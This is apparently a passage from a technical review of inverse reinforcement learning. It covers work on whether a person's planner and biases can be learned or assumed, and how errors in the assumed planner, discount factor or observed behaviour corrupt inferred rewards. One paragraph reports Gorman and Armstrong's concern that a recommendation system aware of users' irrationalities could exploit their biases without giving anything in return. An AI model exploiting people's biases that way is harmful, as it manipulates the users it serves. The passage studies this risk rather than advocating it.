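Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how few extra assumptions an algorithm needs. They represented the planner as a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the steps of a standard planning calculation. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar environments, but noted that this is not enough on its own, because the negated pair also satisfies this assumption.

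They therefore tried two further assumptions. The first was that the demonstrator's rewards are known in some tasks. They learned the planner from 7,000 such tasks, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, with no rewards known. They first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies.

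The tasks were mazes on a 14 × 14 grid with seven rewarding or penalised squares. The twelve simulated demonstrators were of six types, each with and without Boltzmann noise: optimal, short-sighted, giving in to temptation, planning around temptation, overconfident and underconfident. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned.

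| How the network got its planner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it with the rewards, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learned it with the rewards, from no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the method earned 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, as though the inferred rewards were unrelated to what each of them wanted. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start, and it also did better on all five biased demonstrators without noise. Judging the methods by their predictions would therefore have favoured the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

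Shah and colleagues were nevertheless disappointed with learned planners, because the network planned inaccurately. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation earned 98.1%, while the learned planners earned between 86% and 89%. The exact calculation also did better for the biased demonstrators without noise, even though its assumption that they were optimal was false. It did worse than the learned planners when the demonstrators were noisy, earning only 8.7% for two of them. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below the averages for both learned planners. The case for learning the planner is stronger than their summary suggests, at least for demonstrators who are noisy as well as biased. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

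Learning a person's planner can help an observer infer their rewards even if the planner is irrational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

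Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a recommendation system with varying knowledge of its users. They concluded that knowledge of users' irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values, because a system can exploit a bias without giving anything of value in return. They would rather have machines learn values directly than learn biases first and deduce values from behaviour. The theorem still applies, since a direct report of one's values is also behaviour, and interpreting it requires assumptions about how honest and accurate it is.

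### Inferring biases and beliefs when the reward is known

More recent work often fixes the reward and infers the rest. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan well but notice only some of the objects on the road. A driver who skids on ice might not mind the risk of a crash or might not have noticed the ice. Banerjee and colleagues settle this by stipulating the reward, including a penalty of 100 for hitting a parked car, and then estimate how strongly each driver tends to ignore ice, traffic cones or parked cars.

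They simulated 1,000 drivers and observed 125 trips by each. The method recovered a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Parked cars matter so much for planning that the simulated drivers usually attend to them despite the bias, so their behavior seldom reveals it. The most dangerous bias can therefore be among the hardest to detect, even when the reward is known and the list of possible biases is short.

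False beliefs raise the same difficulty, because they too are part of the planner. Suppose the late payment in the take-or-wait example arrives only half the time. A person who waits must value it at at least 4 if they know the odds, but only at least 2 if they wrongly think it is certain. According to Rawat and Rust, economists can identify beliefs when they know the reward, as they do for tennis players choosing where to serve. Otherwise they generally assume that people's beliefs are correct, which restricts the planner.

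*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a less ambitious approach to unknown beliefs and rewards. It treats both as parts of an agent's internal model of the world. Many such models can fit the same behaviour, so the paper works out which actions the agent might take in a changed environment given all the models that fit, rather than choosing one.

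## Misspecification: how wrong the assumed planner may be

Most IRL algorithms assume that the planner is optimal, Boltzmann or entropy-regularised, and infer the reward on that assumption. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves only two choices, assuming a planner or learning one from data. No simple formula describes a real person exactly, so an observer who assumes one is always wrong to some degree. This error matters because a nearly correct planner does not always lead to a nearly correct reward.

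### When an error is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined what it means for an assumed planner f to tolerate a different true planner g. A person with reward R behaves as g(R), and the observer looks for a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). Tolerance requires every R′ that fits to be equivalent to R, whatever R is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards order policies the same way, or only that they have the same optimal policies. The definition also requires that f could produce any behaviour that g produces, and would identify the reward up to equivalence if it were the true planner.

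By their central lemma, an observer who assumes planner f can still infer an adequate reward from a person who uses a different planner g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R, where t changes each reward into an equivalent one. The person then behaves like someone with planner f and reward t(R), so the observer infers t(R), which serves just as well as R.

Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner has this form, but with a harmful alteration. Since (−p)(R) = p(−R), t multiplies the reward by −1, which reverses the policy ordering. No harmless alteration could produce the same behaviour, because p would then behave identically under two rewards that are not equivalent, and the definition excludes such planners. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner when the person has its negation will infer a reward that ranks every policy backwards. The lemma shows what the observer loses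 by assuming the wrong planner, but it cannot show which planner the person has.

### What the standard planners tolerate

An assumed planner can tolerate error only if behaviour carries information that the observer does not need. Optimal behaviour carries no such information, because it reveals only which policies are optimal. A harmless change to the reward therefore leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, and the lemma rules out any planner that behaves differently. Skalse and Abate conclude that the optimal planner tolerates no error.

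An observer can also infer the scale of the reward from Boltzmann behaviour, but the scale does not affect how policies are ranked. An observer who assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 infers rewards half as large, in the same order. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about entropy-regularised experts. In the take-or-wait example, where the immediate reward is known to be 1, an observer who assumes β = 2 infers from the 55% waiting frequency that x is 2.2 instead of 2.4, which still makes waiting better than taking.

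| Assumed planner | Errors tolerated if the policy ordering must be right | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong β | Any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong λ | Some, but with no simple description |

The errors in the middle column may vary with the reward, so a person may choose more carefully when they want some things than when they want others. The column includes no other errors.

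### The most frequent action as a normative assumption

The table's most permissive entry is for a Boltzmann planner when only the optimal policies matter. It allows any pattern of mistakes, as long as the best actions remain the most frequent. The assumption that what a person does most often in a situation is what serves them best can therefore serve as a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is much weaker than assuming a particular formula, but it still excludes the planner that chooses the worst actions. It also excludes the indifferent planner, unless the person takes all actions equally often.

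The assumption narrows down the reward less than it seems to. It still allows a reward of 1 for whatever the person does most often in each state and 0 for everything else. That reward has the right optimal policies in the environment where the observer saw the person, since the best policy there is to take the most frequent action in every state. But the observer could have read this policy off the behaviour without inferring a reward, and the reward can't be used to work out what to do in a new environment.

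The assumption also fails when a bias is strong enough to outweigh good judgement. Suppose the late payment is worth 1.2 to the person now, and temptation makes the immediate payment of 1 feel like 1.1. With β = 1, they wait 52% of the time, and the observer correctly concludes that waiting is better. If temptation makes the immediate payment feel like 1.5, they wait only 43% of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that taking it is better. The same assumption implies that a spelling-bee contestant who usually misspells a certain word wants to misspell it. The assumption allows for random mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann are most concerned with systematic biases.

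### Measuring the error

Equivalence is all or nothing, so these results leave open whether a slightly wrong planner leads to a slightly wrong ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, addressed this with the STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". It is the measure behind their results on transfer, running from 0 for identical policy orderings to 1 for opposite ones. Computing it takes three steps:

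1. Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, leave the policy ordering unchanged. Among all the versions of a reward that differ only in these ways, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Treat this version as a vector and divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two resulting vectors.

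Following one reward when another is true can lead to a worse policy. The largest such loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, always lies between two fixed multiples of the distance between the two rewards.

A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the vectors. Skalse and Abate call such rewards "nearly orthogonal", which is a slight overstatement, since a right angle gives about 0.71. The error is still large. For example, if a person repeatedly chooses among three options and values only the first, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If an observer infers 1, 1 and 0, the distance between the inferred and true rewards is exactly 0.5. That observer might choose the second option for the person, even though no option is worse for them.

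### A wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds for all three standard planners, in any environment where actions affect where the agent goes next, and for any discount factor used to compare the rewards.

The proof uses the failure of transfer between discount factors. Two people with the true discount factor can behave identically even though their rewards rank policies in almost opposite ways under the observer's discount factor. The observer infers the same reward for both people, and because their actual rewards are almost 1 apart, the inferred reward must be at least about 0.5 from one of them. If the comparison uses the true discount factor instead, some rewards that fit the behaviour under the assumed discount factor rank policies very differently under the true one.

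In the take-or-wait example, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 and a late payment worth 2.4 waits 55% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 solves 0.9x − 1 = 0.2 for the value of the late payment, x, and gets 1.33. If the observer also plans with 0.9, waiting still wins, because 0.9 × 1.33 is 1.2. But if a machine plans with the inferred reward and the person's real discount factor, the late payment is worth only 0.5 × 1.33, or 0.67, so the machine takes the immediate 1, though the person would rather wait.

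Keeping the wrong discount factor throughout doesn't solve the problem if the environment changes. If the delay grows to two steps, waiting is worth 0.6 to the person, who should take the reward of 1 instead. The observer calculates the value of waiting as 0.81 × 1.33 = 1.08, and so waits.

An unknown discount factor therefore creates a smaller version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem without any contrived planner. For every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a late payment of x = 1.2/γ fits the 55% waiting frequency exactly, so x could be any number above 1.2. This is arithmetic applied to the example, not one of Skalse and Abate's theorems. Comparing behaviour across two environments helps here, whereas in the original theorem no such comparison can separate a planner and reward from their negations. If the same person waits 40% of the time when the delay is two steps, then γ²x is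 about 0.6. Dividing by γx = 1.2 gives γ = 0.5, so x = 2.4. The observer can therefore learn the discount factor from behaviour, but only by assuming the rest of the planner, including β.

### How small an error matters

As with transfer, even tiny errors matter because potentials have no upper limit. Suppose the observer again does not know u, the reward for starting to wait, and assumes a discount factor that is too high by δ. The observer then accepts any u and x that give waiting a value of 1.2 under the assumed discount factor. Under the true one, waiting is worth 1.2 − δx, so taking looks better once x exceeds 0.2/δ.

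With δ = 0.4, as in the example, any x above 0.5 reverses the choice. With δ = 0.001, x must be above 200, which is hard to believe when the immediate payment is worth 1. So how accurately the observer must know the discount factor depends on how large a reward they are willing to consider and how strong the person's preference is. If the person waits only 50.1% of the time, the observer can tolerate far less error. This matters in practice because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

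Errors about the transition dynamics have similar effects. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves on a grid with a slippery floor, where trying to move right takes it one square right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The average reward for this action is 1 if every outcome gives 1, and also if straight right gives −1 and each diagonal gives 2. An observer who wrongly believes that the floor is slippery, and sees someone move right on a dry floor, may infer the second reward, which penalises every step right on the dry floor. Again, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible however small the error, although smaller errors need larger rewards to have this effect.

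A preference for simple rewards does not by itself restore tolerance of errors in the assumed planner. Skalse and Abate proved that when rewards are judged only as equivalent or not, the rule an algorithm uses to choose among compatible rewards does not affect which errors it tolerates. Restricting the possible rewards can help if the true reward also satisfies the restriction. For instance, if only one kind of step can carry a reward, potential shaping cannot produce other allowed rewards, and the proof for discount factors no longer applies.

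But the error remains even without the ambiguity. In the first version of the example, x was the only unknown, and the wrong discount factor still led to the wrong choice after a two-step delay.

### Small errors in the observed behaviour

An observer usually estimates a person's policy from a limited number of choices. Someone who waits 55% of the time has about a 13% chance of waiting fewer than 50 times in 100 choices. Even an observer who assumes the right planner would then conclude that the person prefers to take the 1.

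Skalse and Abate proved that a planner tolerates small changes in behaviour exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous planner has this property. A planner is continuous if a small enough change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly, as is true of both noisy planners. For them, even a tiny change in the observed policy can put the inferred reward almost as far as possible from the true one.

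The proof relies on rewards close to zero, under which a person is almost indifferent. In the take-or-wait example, waiting 50.5% of the time implies that x is 2.04, and waiting 49.5% of the time implies 1.96. These rewards give opposite orderings, so their distance is 1. Skalse and Abate accept that rewards near zero are unlikely in practice, but they proved that requiring a minimum size does not help, because potential shaping can make a reward as large as required while the person stays almost indifferent between policies.

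This result is less worrying than the one about discount factors. The STARC distance measures a loss relative to the difference in value between the best and worst policies, and here the person loses only about 0.02 from the wrong choice. Requiring a minimum difference would exclude such cases and better express the idea that the person cares what happens. The observer can also recognize the danger when the frequencies are nearly even, but has no such warning of a wrong discount factor within a single environment.

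### A more optimistic result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too began with a negative result. In any environment with continuous actions, and for any set of demonstrations, a true planner can be almost identical to the assumed one and still make the inferred reward badly wrong. In their construction, the person is biased towards exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, a bias the researchers consider unlikely in practice.

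Hong and colleagues then proved that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between the true and assumed policies. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action attractive again. They also give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

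For a wrong discount factor, they proved that the divergence is at most

2kM|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where k is the number of actions, M is the largest possible reward, and γ and γ′ are the true and assumed discount factors. The bound shrinks to zero as the error does, but it can be very loose. In the take-or-wait example, with M = 2.4 and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, it is about 77, while the actual divergence is about 0.1.

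Hong and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue to a goal of unknown value, with a 30% chance of straying at each step. The error in the inferred value grew steadily with the person's short-sightedness and with their overconfidence about staying on course. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of where they were trying to land improved as the assumed planner came closer to their real behaviour.

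Skalse and Abate object that straight-line distance between rewards is a poor measure of error. Doubling a reward can move it far from the original without changing how it orders policies, and two tiny rewards can be close together yet order policies in opposite ways. The objection is right in general, but it matters less in these experiments, where the unknown is a single number with a clear meaning, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and complain that Hong and colleagues do not establish when to expect it.

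Their most important objection is that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity as separate from misspecification, but the proof about discount factors shows that the two are connected, because the worst damage comes from rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Improving the planner can steadily improve the inferred reward when outside knowledge has reduced the reward to a few well-identified numbers, but this is not guaranteed without such knowledge.

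Other studies examine particular kinds of error. According to Skalse and Abate, Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) showed that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. Luca Viano and colleagues (2021) studied mistakes about the transition dynamics and proposed an algorithm meant to withstand them. The experiments in *Human irrationality* confirmed that assuming the wrong planner can cause large errors, which shrink as the assumed planner becomes more accurate.

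More recent papers treat misspecification as a known limitation. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong planner almost always produces a wrong reward, and gives this as a reason to learn from examples instead. That summary fits their results on policy orderings better than their results on optimal policies, where a Boltzmann planner is robust to a large class of errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong planner still yields a well-defined reward, though not necessarily the agent's own. An algorithm can therefore return a precise answer without any sign that its planner is wrong.

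*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for experts who depart from the assumed planner, provided that some reward close to their true one would explain their behaviour under that planner. The inferred reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This condition closely resembles Skalse and Abate's lemma, but it allows a small change to the reward where the lemma allows a harmless one. It excludes the negated planner whenever the person's preferences are strong, because −R is then far from R. But the observer cannot check the condition by watching the expert, because the negated pair fits the expert's behaviour equally well.
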